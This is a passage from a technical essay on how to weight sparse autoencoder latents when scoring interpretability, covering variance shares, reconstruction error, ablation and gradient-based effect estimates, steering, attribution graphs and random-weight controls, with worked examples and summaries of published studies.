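Counting firings shows how often a latent is active, but not how much of the activation vector it reproduces. For a whole dictionary, the standard measure of that is the fraction of variance explained, which O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write as

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

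Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, so $x - \hat{x}$ is the error term, and Var is the sum of the variances of the vector's components. The FVE is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained.

Suppose each latent $i$ had a share $v_i$ of the variance, and the shares added up to the explained variance. The fraction of the activation's variance that interpretable latents explain would then be

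$$\frac{\sum_i v_i s_i}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \mathrm{FVE} \times S_{\text{var}}$$

where $S_{\text{var}}$ is the variance-weighted score. If a dictionary explains 80% of the variance and its variance-weighted score is 60%, interpretable latents explain 48% of the variance. Uninterpretable latents explain another 32%, and the error term holds the last 20%. The calculation is only as good as the shares, and there is no single right way to define them.

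### Dividing variance among latents

The obvious measure of a latent's share of the variance is its energy, $\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\|d_i\|^2$, the average squared length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Energies add up to the total only if the latents' contributions don't overlap. Suppose latents A and B fire on the same token and each adds a vector of length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Each vector has a squared length of 1, but their sum has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. The extra 1.6 comes from the overlap between the two vectors, so it can't be assigned to either latent alone.

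Other definitions handle the 1.6 differently. One is the rise in squared error when we remove a latent and leave the rest alone. Another adds the latents to an empty reconstruction one by one and credits each with the reduction in error at its turn, which depends on the order. Averaging that credit over all possible orders removes the dependence. Economists call the result the Shapley value. If A and B together reconstruct the activation exactly, the shares are:

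| Definition | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rise in error when removed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain when added, A first | 2.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Average over both orders | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

If only A is interpretable, the variance-weighted score is 50% by energy, 72% if we add A first and 28% if we add B first. The effect of removing A also changes if B's activation can adjust. B could then fire at 1.8 instead of 1 and leave an error of only 0.36, because most of A's contribution lies along B's direction.

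Averaging over orders sounds impossible for a dictionary of 100,000 latents, but it has a simple formula. Write $c_i = f_i d_i$ for the vector that latent $i$ adds. In a random order, any other latent comes before $i$ half the time, so $i$ absorbs half of each overlap, and the average works out as

$$v_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[c_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j c_j + 2\varepsilon\Big)\Big]$$

A latent's share is large when its contribution points the same way as the whole reconstruction. The term with $\varepsilon$ corrects for latents that fire too weakly or too strongly. The shares add up to the total reduction in error, but some can be negative. For example, if latent A adds a vector of length 1 and latent B adds one of length 0.5, with a cosine of −0.8 between them, B's share is −0.15. A score needs a rule for latents with negative shares, just as it needs one for latents whose removal lowers the loss.

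Dividing up the variance cannot show whether the latents have found the right concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three concepts at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, where the last two point in exactly opposite directions and mostly cancel in the activation. The SAE's three latents have values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. They reconstruct the activation perfectly, but they put the second concept at a fifth of its true strength and miss the third. Cui and colleagues prove that the gap between the error in the activation and the error in the concepts depends on how the concepts' directions overlap.

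### Measuring from the average

Energy is measured from zero rather than from the mean, so it overstates how much variance dense latents explain. For example, a latent with a unit-length decoder direction that fires at strength 1 on 90% of tokens has an energy of 0.9 but a variance of 0.09, because a constant offset could replace most of its contribution.

Measuring each latent's variance separately can also miss some of the total. Suppose a quantity is +1 on half of all tokens and −1 on the other half, and a pair of opposite latents represents it, like those Sun and colleagues found. The quantity has a variance of 1. Each latent has an energy of 0.5, so the energies sum to 1, but each has a variance of only 0.25. The missing half arises because one latent is off whenever the other is on. Applying the average-over-orders formula to deviations from the mean solves both problems. It gives each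 member of the pair 0.5 and the nearly constant latent little credit, and the shares add up to the explained variance in the FVE formula.

Centring does not help when a few directions vary far more than the rest. In the models with massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, the SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, and it contributes less than 0.3% of the total error. If that direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, nearly all the error is in the remaining $1 - w_1$, so the fraction unexplained there is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the overall fraction. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance overall but leave 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, standard SAEs with 64 active latents leave 12–33% of this "content" variance unexplained.

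A variance-weighted interpretability score for Qwen-2.5-7B would depend almost entirely on whether people could interpret the few latents that represent one direction. The factor for this model is about 890, so that direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. The score would be about 0.1% if people could interpret every latent except those few, and about 99.9% if they could interpret only those few. For such models, a score that uses only the content variance is far more informative. In Qwen-2.5-7B, interpretable latents could explain at most 67% of the content variance unless the SAE itself improved.

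### A measurement on one task

Few studies have measured how much variance interpreted latents explain. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a preprint from May, does so for GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter language model. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The sentences all follow one template, with 16 names, seven places and seven objects. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the model's layer-9 activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts, then measured variance explained on 500 others.

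For each of the 16 names, at least one latent fires strongly (average activation between 30 and 52) when that name is the right answer, and weakly or not at all when it is the repeated name. Munigety took the fifteen most selective of these latents as the interpreted set and decoded them with every other latent set to zero.

| Latents kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 99.7% |
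| Twenty largest on each prompt | 95% |
| Ten largest on each prompt | 84% |
| Largest on each prompt | 25% |
| Fifteen name latents | 30.7% |
| Most selective name latent | 3.4% |

Munigety concludes that the interpreted latents cover a clear minority of what the activation encodes. But comparing them with the ten largest latents exaggerates the contrast, because those ten are chosen separately for each prompt, while the fifteen name latents are fixed. Each prompt has one right answer, so probably only one or two of the fifteen fire strongly on it. Compared with the 25% for the single largest latent, 30.7% is a reasonable result.

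The 30.7% also doesn't estimate how much of the variance is interpretable, because nobody tried to explain the other thousand or so latents. Some of them may track the place, the object or the order of the names. When Munigety tested eight names absent from the training prompts, none of the ten most selective latents was the strongest for any of them. Three other latents were the strongest instead, each responding to two or more of the names. A person might well have found those three interpretable, but they were outside the set.

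The figure also depends on how we define a share of the variance. Decoding the fifteen latents alone measures how much variance they explain when they are added first. By that measure, A and B would each explain 72% of the variance, for a total of 144%. We therefore can't subtract 30.7 from 99.7 and conclude that the remaining latents explain exactly 69%.

These results cover one position in one sentence template. The template allows only 23,520 different prompts, so explaining 99.7% of the variance is much easier than it would be on ordinary text. The SAE is also small, and Munigety expects the exact numbers to change with a larger one. Still, the experiment shows that a convincing set of latents for a task can leave most of the variance to latents that nobody has examined, even when the SAE's reconstruction error is negligible.

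### What the dictionary leaves out

On ordinary text the error term is larger, and we have to count it as uninterpreted when we estimate how much of the activation we understand. Making the dictionary bigger reduces the error, but apparently not to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the best fit to the error as dictionaries grow is a power law plus a constant, and that nobody has explained the constant. The review lists possible sources of error, including dense structure that a sparse dictionary represents badly and concepts that lie along curves instead of straight directions. It notes that curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent error, since more latents can approximate a curve more finely.

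An SAE's error is partly predictable from the activation it is reconstructing. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from activations to SAE errors in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted it on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length, which measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation, was more predictable, with a linear prediction explaining 70–95% of its variance. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

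Missing latents should produce some linearly predictable error. If the model uses a direction for which the dictionary has no latent, the activation's component along that direction ends up in the error, and a linear map can predict it from the activation. The part that no linear map predicts is harder to explain. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, Engels and colleagues found that this nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, while the linear part shrank. If the trend continues, large enough dictionaries will find most of the missing directions but still leave the nonlinear error.

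To test how the linear and nonlinear parts of SAE error differ, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, chosen because its two parts were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. The latents from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable at every decile of activation strength. If the original error held 20% of the activation's variance, the two new SAEs would together recover about 9 of those 20 percentage points, and only the interpretable share of those 9 would count as understood.

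A more powerful encoder, which searched for the best active latents on each token instead of computing them in one step, cut the total error by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part. The error therefore seems to come more from what the SAE's latents can represent than from how the SAE picks them. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of the total error from the SAE reconstructions of other components that feed into the same layer.

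Part of the error may remain even in an SAE that optimizes its training objective correctly. Dorrell shows that an SAE can stably leave a quantity in the error, even one that varies widely, when a latent for it would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the sparsity penalty. A stronger penalty leaves more in the error. Suppose 200 weak quantities each contribute 0.02 to the squared length of the activation on a typical token, and each active latent adds 0.05 to the penalty. A latent for any one of them would increase the loss, so the SAE represents none of them, although together they contribute 4.

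The variance explained also depends on the text the SAE trains on. Dorrell tested SAEs trained on web text on other datasets, and the clearest cases of structure that should have had latents but didn't involved whitespace in computer code. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. At every level of sparsity, these explained 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their error was smaller, and less of it was linearly predictable, as we would expect if the general SAEs lacked latents for medical concepts. The comparison probably favored the medical SAEs because the test text resembled their training text, but this also supports the point that a dictionary explains a different fraction of the variance on different text.

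A linear map can predict half the error, but that doesn't tell us what the error represents, and for Gemma 2 9B the map itself has about 13 million coefficients. The result does suggest that better dictionaries could make some of the error interpretable, while the nonlinear part may need a different method.

### Studies that weight latents by energy

Energy weighting is used more often to pick out important latents than to score interpretability, and its definition varies. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) defines energy as a latent's average activation, without squaring it. Squaring can change which latents rank as more important. A latent that fires on one input in 1,000 at strength 10 has a mean activation of 0.01 and a mean square of 0.1. One that fires on half of all inputs at strength 0.1 has a mean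 activation of 0.05 and a mean square of 0.005. The dense latent is five times as important by mean activation, but the rare one is 20 times as important by mean square.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on models that represent images and text in a shared space. The 512 latents with the most energy accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Across five SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.16 when every latent counted equally, but 0.92 among the top 512 of each run.

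Delisle and Tan found the opposite in models with one dominant direction, but not after they removed that direction. Both studies suggest that without such a direction, the latents that account for most of the reconstruction are the ones that training finds reliably.

With activation this concentrated, an energy-weighted score would require few ratings, since raters who judged 512 latents would cover 99% of the activation. Papadimitriou and colleagues did not rate interpretability, so their study doesn't provide such a score. The closest evidence comes from Dreyer and colleagues, who found that CLIP latents with stronger top activations were clearer. If clarity also rises with energy, an energy-weighted score for CLIP would be higher than the uniform score, whereas frequency weighting lowered the score for the Gemma dictionaries.

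Squaring activations also gives more weight to the firings that people understand best. The hypothetical latent scores 19% by share of firings, 61% by share of activation mass and 94% by share of squared activation. A dictionary can therefore have a high variance-weighted score even when most of its firings are unexplained.

### When variance is a poor guide

Reconstructing an activation is useful only if the reconstructed parts affect what the model does. Suppose an activation varies along two directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Moving one unit along the first direction changes the score of some next token by 0.01, and moving one unit along the second changes it by 1. The first direction has 99% of the activation variance but causes only 1% of the variance in the token's score. An SAE trained to minimise squared error will reconstruct the first direction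 before the second, and a variance-weighted score will give more credit for explaining the first. The nullspace latents in Gemma 2 lie along directions like the first, although some of them affect the prediction in another way.

In Munigety's experiment, the fifteen name latents also affected the output less than one might expect from the variance they explain. Ablating all fifteen at the last token reduced the model's average preference for the right name over the repeated one from 3.71 to 3.33, about 10%, and the model still chose correctly on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety attributes this to redundant routes to the answer, which limit the effect of losing any one of them.

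Variance is a better guide to how the error term as a whole affects the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation in Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much the model's predictions improved. Each part mostly helped about as much as its size predicted, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. A variance-weighted account therefore can't leave out the nonlinear error as harmless noise.

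Dreyer and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the importance of individual latents in CLIP. They deleted latents in order of rank and measured how quickly the model's match between an image and its class name deteriorated, then started with no latents and added them back. Ranking by energy, which here meant activation times the length of the decoder direction, worked better than a random order but worse than ranking by activation times gradient, an estimate of how much the output would change without the latent. A latent's energy on a given image doesn't depend on which class name the image is compared with, but the latent can raise the match with one name and lower it with another.

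## Are the latents that affect the output interpretable?

There are several ways to weight latents by their effect on the output. One is activation times gradient, which ranked CLIP latents better than energy did. On the few tasks where researchers have rated the latents with the largest effects, those latents are easier to understand than randomly drawn ones. The evidence covers small samples, and most of it comes from small models.

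### Measuring a latent's effect

To measure an effect, we first need a number $m(x)$ computed from the model's output on input $x$, such as the prediction loss or the score of one token. Ablation changes the latent's activation from $f_i$ to some other value $f_i'$, then runs the rest of the model again:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i(x) = m(x \mid f_i \leftarrow f_i') - m(x)$$

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) call this the latent's indirect effect. They studied Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and kept the error term fixed so that only the latent changed. The new value $f_i'$ can be zero, the latent's average, or its value on a contrasting input. For example, they compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If giving a latent its value from the plural prompt moves the model toward "are", the latent carries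 information about grammatical number.

Setting a latent to zero has no effect on tokens where it is already zero, so exact ablation needs one extra run for each active latent on each token. That is about 50 runs per token for an SAE with an L0 of 50, which becomes expensive over a large text sample. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a linear estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

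When $f_i' = 0$, this is minus the activation times the gradient. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every latent.

The estimate fails when the output responds to the latent along a curve. Suppose $m = 1 - e^{-f}$ and the latent fires at $f = 3$. Removing it lowers $m$ by 0.95. But the curve is almost flat at 3, so activation times gradient gives only 0.15. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at $N$ points between the new value and the original one:

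$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{\,\mathrm{ig}} = (f_i' - f_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{f_i' + \frac{k}{N}(f_i - f_i')}$$

With ten points, the estimated drop in the example is 1.10, much closer to the true drop. Marks and colleagues found the plain gradient accurate for most latents and error terms but sometimes too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used the integrated version with $N = 10$.

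Steering pushes a latent up instead of removing it. As Wang and colleagues write it, the activation becomes

$$x^{\mathrm{steer}} = x + \alpha\, f_i^{\max}\, d_i$$

where $f_i^{\max}$ is a reference strength such as the latent's maximum activation and $\alpha$ is a multiplier that the experimenter chooses. Steering shows what a latent's direction can do when we force it on. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens might steer the model powerfully while contributing almost nothing to its ordinary behaviour. Ablation and its approximations are therefore the better source of weights for an effect-weighted score.

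### Why effects do not add up

Redundant latents each look unimportant when we remove them one at a time, as with the dense latents in the invented dictionary. Latents that matter only in combination can instead look too important. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 1 point only if latents A and B are both active. Removing either or both lowers that preference by 1 point, so the individual effects sum to 2, twice the joint effect. If either latent were enough by itself, the individual effects would sum to 0. Averaging over the order of removal gives each latent 0.5 in both cases. That average had a simple formula for variance, because squared error involves latents only one or two at a time. A network's output can depend on many latents jointly, so we would have to compute the average from many ablation runs.

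Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Suppose a latent directly adds 1 to the correct token's score, and a later component adds 0.7 only when that score is low. Ablating the latent then lowers the score by 0.3. The gradient estimate of its effect would be 1, because the later component is inactive, with no gradient, in the original run. Weighting by ablation would therefore give this latent less than a third of the weight that weighting by gradient would.

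The way we average over inputs matters too. Marks and colleagues average the signed effects over examples and then select the latents whose averages are far from zero. A latent that raises $m$ by 1 on half the examples and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, but an average absolute effect of 1. The absolute average makes more sense for judging how much of the model's behaviour passes through a latent, but it also counts small random effects that would otherwise cancel.

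### Which output to measure

The choice of $m$ changes the weights. A common alternative to the prediction loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction moves. With $p$ for the original probabilities and $q$ for those after ablation, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{j} p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and ablating a latent changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51 whichever token comes next, but the loss falls by 0.59 if it is the first and rises by 1.61 if it is the second. When both are equally common, the loss rises by 0.51 on average, the same as the divergence.

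The two measures therefore agree on average when the model's probabilities match how often the tokens occur. They disagree most about latents that cause the model's mistakes. If the first token always came next in this kind of text, the latent would have a negative weight under loss and a positive one under divergence. Divergence seems better for measuring how much of the model's computation we understand, since the model's mistakes are part of that computation.

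A task score doesn't measure most of what latents do. A latent that raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally doesn't change the difference between them, even if it changes the prediction a great deal. A latent that only makes the model more or less confident can change the loss without changing the model's top answer. A latent's weight on one task may therefore be a poor predictor of its weight on ordinary text.

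### Ratings of latents with large effects

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They asked people to rate the interpretability of latents and neurons from 0 to 100. Some were sampled uniformly at random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effects on one of two tasks. In the first task, the model had to choose a verb form after a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". In the second, a classifier built on the model's activations predicted a person's profession from a short biography in the Bias in Bios dataset.

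| | Random sample | Top 30, verb agreement | Top 30, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |

The influential latents scored 10 points higher than the random ones on the first task and 29 points higher on the second. Influential neurons scored about the same as random neurons, so units with large effects are not easier to interpret in general. Raters saw both the text on which each latent fires and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, so their ratings cover more than most automated scores do.

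Thirty latents per task is a small sample. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited through a Slack channel. They often described latents by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked grammar ("plural nouns"). This may have lowered the ratings for verb agreement, which depends on grammar.

To turn these ratings into an effect-weighted score, we would also need to know what share of the total effect comes from the top 30 latents. If the share were 70% for the biographies and the remaining latents had an average rating of 52.8, the effect-weighted rating would be about 73, compared with 53 for the uniformly weighted rating.

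A second experiment tested whether people understood the influential latents well enough to predict what removing them would do. The team trained the profession classifier on biographies where gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its output matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%. A person then inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit, the nodes with large effects, and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance, and accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier then raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The person's interpretations were therefore accurate enough to guide a useful edit, though only for a simple classifier on a tiny model.

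The same study gives some idea of how much of a task people can account for. Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's average score, $m(C)$ is its score with every node outside the circuit set to its average, and $m(\emptyset)$ is its score with every node set to its average. For verb agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes had a faithfulness above one half, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500. To keep the number of nodes small enough to annotate by hand, the team used a stricter threshold for one version of the task. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

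Some of the nodes are SAE error terms, which nobody has interpreted. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely reduced the best performance any circuit could reach. An effect-weighted score that covers only latents omits these terms, just as a variance-weighted score omits the unexplained variance.

### Latents that recur across training runs

In a larger comparison, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. The researchers counted a latent as recurring in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in that run. They called latents stable if they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%.

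Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this, the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Judging by the averages, the unstable group accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings. Removing the stable latents still reduced the variance explained far more, and it raised the model's next-token loss far more when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

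The stable latents also scored higher than the unstable ones in SAEBench's detection test, and the share with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as large. Among latents that scored above 0.7, explanations for unstable latents used the word "substring" more often than those for stable latents (38.9% vs. 11.3%) and the word "phrase" less often (4.1% vs. 32.0%).

In this dictionary, the group with more effect on the output was also easier to interpret, which suggests that weighting by effect would raise the score. But Gerasimov and colleagues compared two groups and did not weight individual latents. They defined the groups by stability, so many influential latents may fall into neither. The result doesn't contradict the finding that frequent latents are harder to interpret, because both groups are far from dense, firing on less than 1% of tokens on average.

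### How many latents matter for one answer

If a few latents account for most of the effect on the output, a team could rate only those. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how concentrated the effect is, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents on layer 9 of the chat model Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer appears in an accompanying passage. The paper's method, GradSAE, multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the model's score for its own answer, averages over the input tokens, and keeps only latents with a positive influence on the answer.

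They took questions that the model answered correctly and removed the highest-ranked latents from every token. For comparison, they ranked latents by average activation alone. The table shows the share of answers that still exactly matched the correct one.

| Latents removed | Ranked by activation × gradient | Ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| Top 10 | 51.2% | 91.8% |
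| Top 30 | 37.8% | 75.4% |
| Top 51 or so | 30.6% | 53.4% |
| Bottom 51 or so | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Removing a single latent was enough to make one answer in five wrong. The gap between the gradient and activation rankings was wider at later layers. At layer 20, removing about the top 51 latents left 9.1% of the answers correct with the gradient ranking and 73.8% with the activation ranking. The 51 strongest latents by activation included only 18% of the 51 most influential, which is some evidence that weights based on activation and weights based on effect can favour quite different latents.

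Shu and colleagues infer that the vast majority of latents don't influence the output, but the experiment gives weaker support for this than it seems to. Each group contains 51 latents, half of the roughly 103 active per example. If both rankings split the same 103 latents in half, the bottom halves would overlap about as much as the top halves, which shared 18% of their members. The bottom groups shared only 0.33%, so the rankings must draw on a larger pool, presumably every latent that fires anywhere in the passage. The 51 lowest-ranked latents would then be a small part of that pool, and their lack of influence is little evidence about the latents in the middle. Shu and colleagues also didn't rate interpretability, so the influential latents may or may not be interpretable.

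### Steering and explanations based on outputs

The explanation of a latent with a large effect may not describe that effect, and steering is one way to test whether it does. Wang and colleagues found a weak rank correlation of 0.298 between interpretability and steering (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the association is probably real.

The correlation between the interpretability score and steering was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token (L0), but it fell to 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs, and most could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, the interpretability score is a better guide to steering in the sparser dictionaries that researchers usually prefer.

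A language model rates the text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero. The scores were low, averaging between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three models.

Selecting latents by their effect on the output raised the scores considerably. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who found that many latents can't steer a model and introduced an "output score" to pick out those that can. Wang and colleagues proposed a different measure, based on how confident the model is in its $k$ likeliest next tokens:

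$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j \qquad\qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p^{\text{amplified}}) - C_k(p)$$

They amplified one latent at a time and favoured those with the largest change in $C_k$ in either direction ($\Delta C_k$). On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selecting latents, 0.233 when selecting them by output score and 0.328 when selecting them by $\Delta C_k$. They kept whichever group of latents steered best for each SAE, so part of the improvement may come from picking the best group.

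They then compared each SAE's interpretability score with its percentage gain from this selection and found a correlation of about −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best. I don't think the comparison shows this, because the interpretability score still describes the whole SAE rather than the selected latents. Percentage gain also favours SAEs that start with low steering scores. If selection added 0.2 to every SAE's steering score, one that started at 0.1 would gain 200% and one that started at 0.2 would gain 100%.

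One way to address this mismatch is to explain latents by their effect on the output. We can list the next tokens that a latent promotes, or compare the text the model generates with and without the latent. This helps most with latents whose meaning is clear from the tokens they promote, such as the alphabet latents in Gemma 2.

An effect-weighted score should use interpretability ratings that cover each latent's effect on the output. Otherwise, a latent can get a large weight for its effect but a rating based only on what makes it fire. For example, a latent might fire reliably on sports reports and mainly promote past-tense verbs. A judge who sees only the sports reports would rate "sports reporting" as an excellent explanation, even though it doesn't describe what the latent does to the prediction.

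### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching gives a latent's total effect on the output but doesn't show the route it takes. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace the influence step by step. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. On a given prompt, it adds error nodes to make up the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the real MLP outputs, and it fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

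With those held fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which can be the prompt's tokens, other latents or error nodes. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. To measure influence, the method takes the absolute values of the edges entering each node and scales them to sum to 1. It then multiplies these shares along each path from the output back to an earlier node to get that path's influence, and adds up the paths to get the node's total influence.

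Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or latents, averaged over nodes weighted by their influence.

A small invented graph shows how the two differ. Suppose the output gets 50% of its input from latent A, 30% from latent B and 20% from an error node. Latent A gets 80% of its input from tokens and 20% from an error node, and latent B gets 50% from each.

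- The replacement score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55%.
- The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 75%.

The replacement score is lower because any error node ends the path, whereas the completeness score gives partial credit to a node with some explained input.

Neither score depends on whether anyone can interpret the latents. In the invented graph, if people could interpret A but not B, only 40% of the influence would run from tokens to output entirely through interpretable latents. This share shrinks as paths get longer. If 80% of the influence at each step passed through interpretable latents, independently of the other steps, a path through four latents would be interpretable throughout only 41% of the time. A team could compute this share by rating the interpretability of each latent in the graph and multiplying the ratings along each path.

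The graph also leaves out why the model attended to particular tokens, because the attention patterns are fixed. It shows what information moves between those tokens, but even a replacement score of 100% and a clear label on every latent would not explain the attention.

### Controls with random weights

An interpretable latent could reflect patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model learned. One way to check this is to train a dictionary on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and score its latents in the same way.

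In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran this control on a one-layer model, and their automated scores clearly distinguished the trained network from the random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and scored 100 latents from each SAE with a fuzzing test.

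The team used several kinds of random network. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number drawn from a distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A third was the Pythia model before training. They also ran the trained model on noise, using a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so nothing in the input was consistent.

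In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for noise were near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. The two studies therefore agree about small models but disagree as models grow. Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, since most words are absent from most passages, and that a random network may preserve this structure for the SAE to find.

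Latents from trained and random networks differed even where their scores did not. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained networks, while those in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent that fires only on the word "bank" is easy to explain and gets a high score, but it may show only that the network can tell words apart.

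Gerasimov and colleagues also found high detection scores for a randomly initialised GPT-2. SAEs trained on that model found different latents in each training run, whereas many latents from the trained model recurred in nearly every run. They therefore propose stability as an additional test of whether a latent reflects something in the model. Stability would not be enough by itself, because some unstable latents lie in a subspace that every run finds.

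The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are a different control, because they leave the language model intact. Of the three versions, the one with the best interpretability result let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit has 36% of its squared length outside its starting direction, which leaves a good deal of room for learning. When the team instead fixed the encoder at random values and trained just the thresholds and decoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

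Their causal test also did not separate some of the random versions from ordinary SAEs. It uses RAVEL, a benchmark that swaps latent values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", to change one fact about the first without changing the others. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more. The version with partly free decoder directions reached 0.78, and even the version with fully random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Because the test is trained to choose which of tens of thousands of latents to swap, it may find a useful combination even if no single latent matches a concept.

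*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a method that used a trained SAE to detect whether a model had undergone supervised fine-tuning. The method still worked when the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions, at the same width and roughly the same L0, so they concluded that the result was not evidence about the trained latents.

Weighting by effect doesn't automatically solve this problem. Ablating a random network's latents also changes its output, so the network's divergence-weighted score could be high. Weighting by loss is safer, because a random network predicts text so badly that removing a latent doesn't consistently increase the loss. Heap and colleagues similarly regard loss recovered as meaningful only for the trained model.

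### The missing effect-weighted score

None of these studies reports how much of a whole dictionary's effect on the output comes from interpretable latents. Marks and colleagues rated the most influential latents on two tasks, Gerasimov and colleagues compared two groups of latents, and Shu and colleagues measured influence without rating the latents. Such a measure may have been published elsewhere, but it is not a standard part of SAE evaluation.

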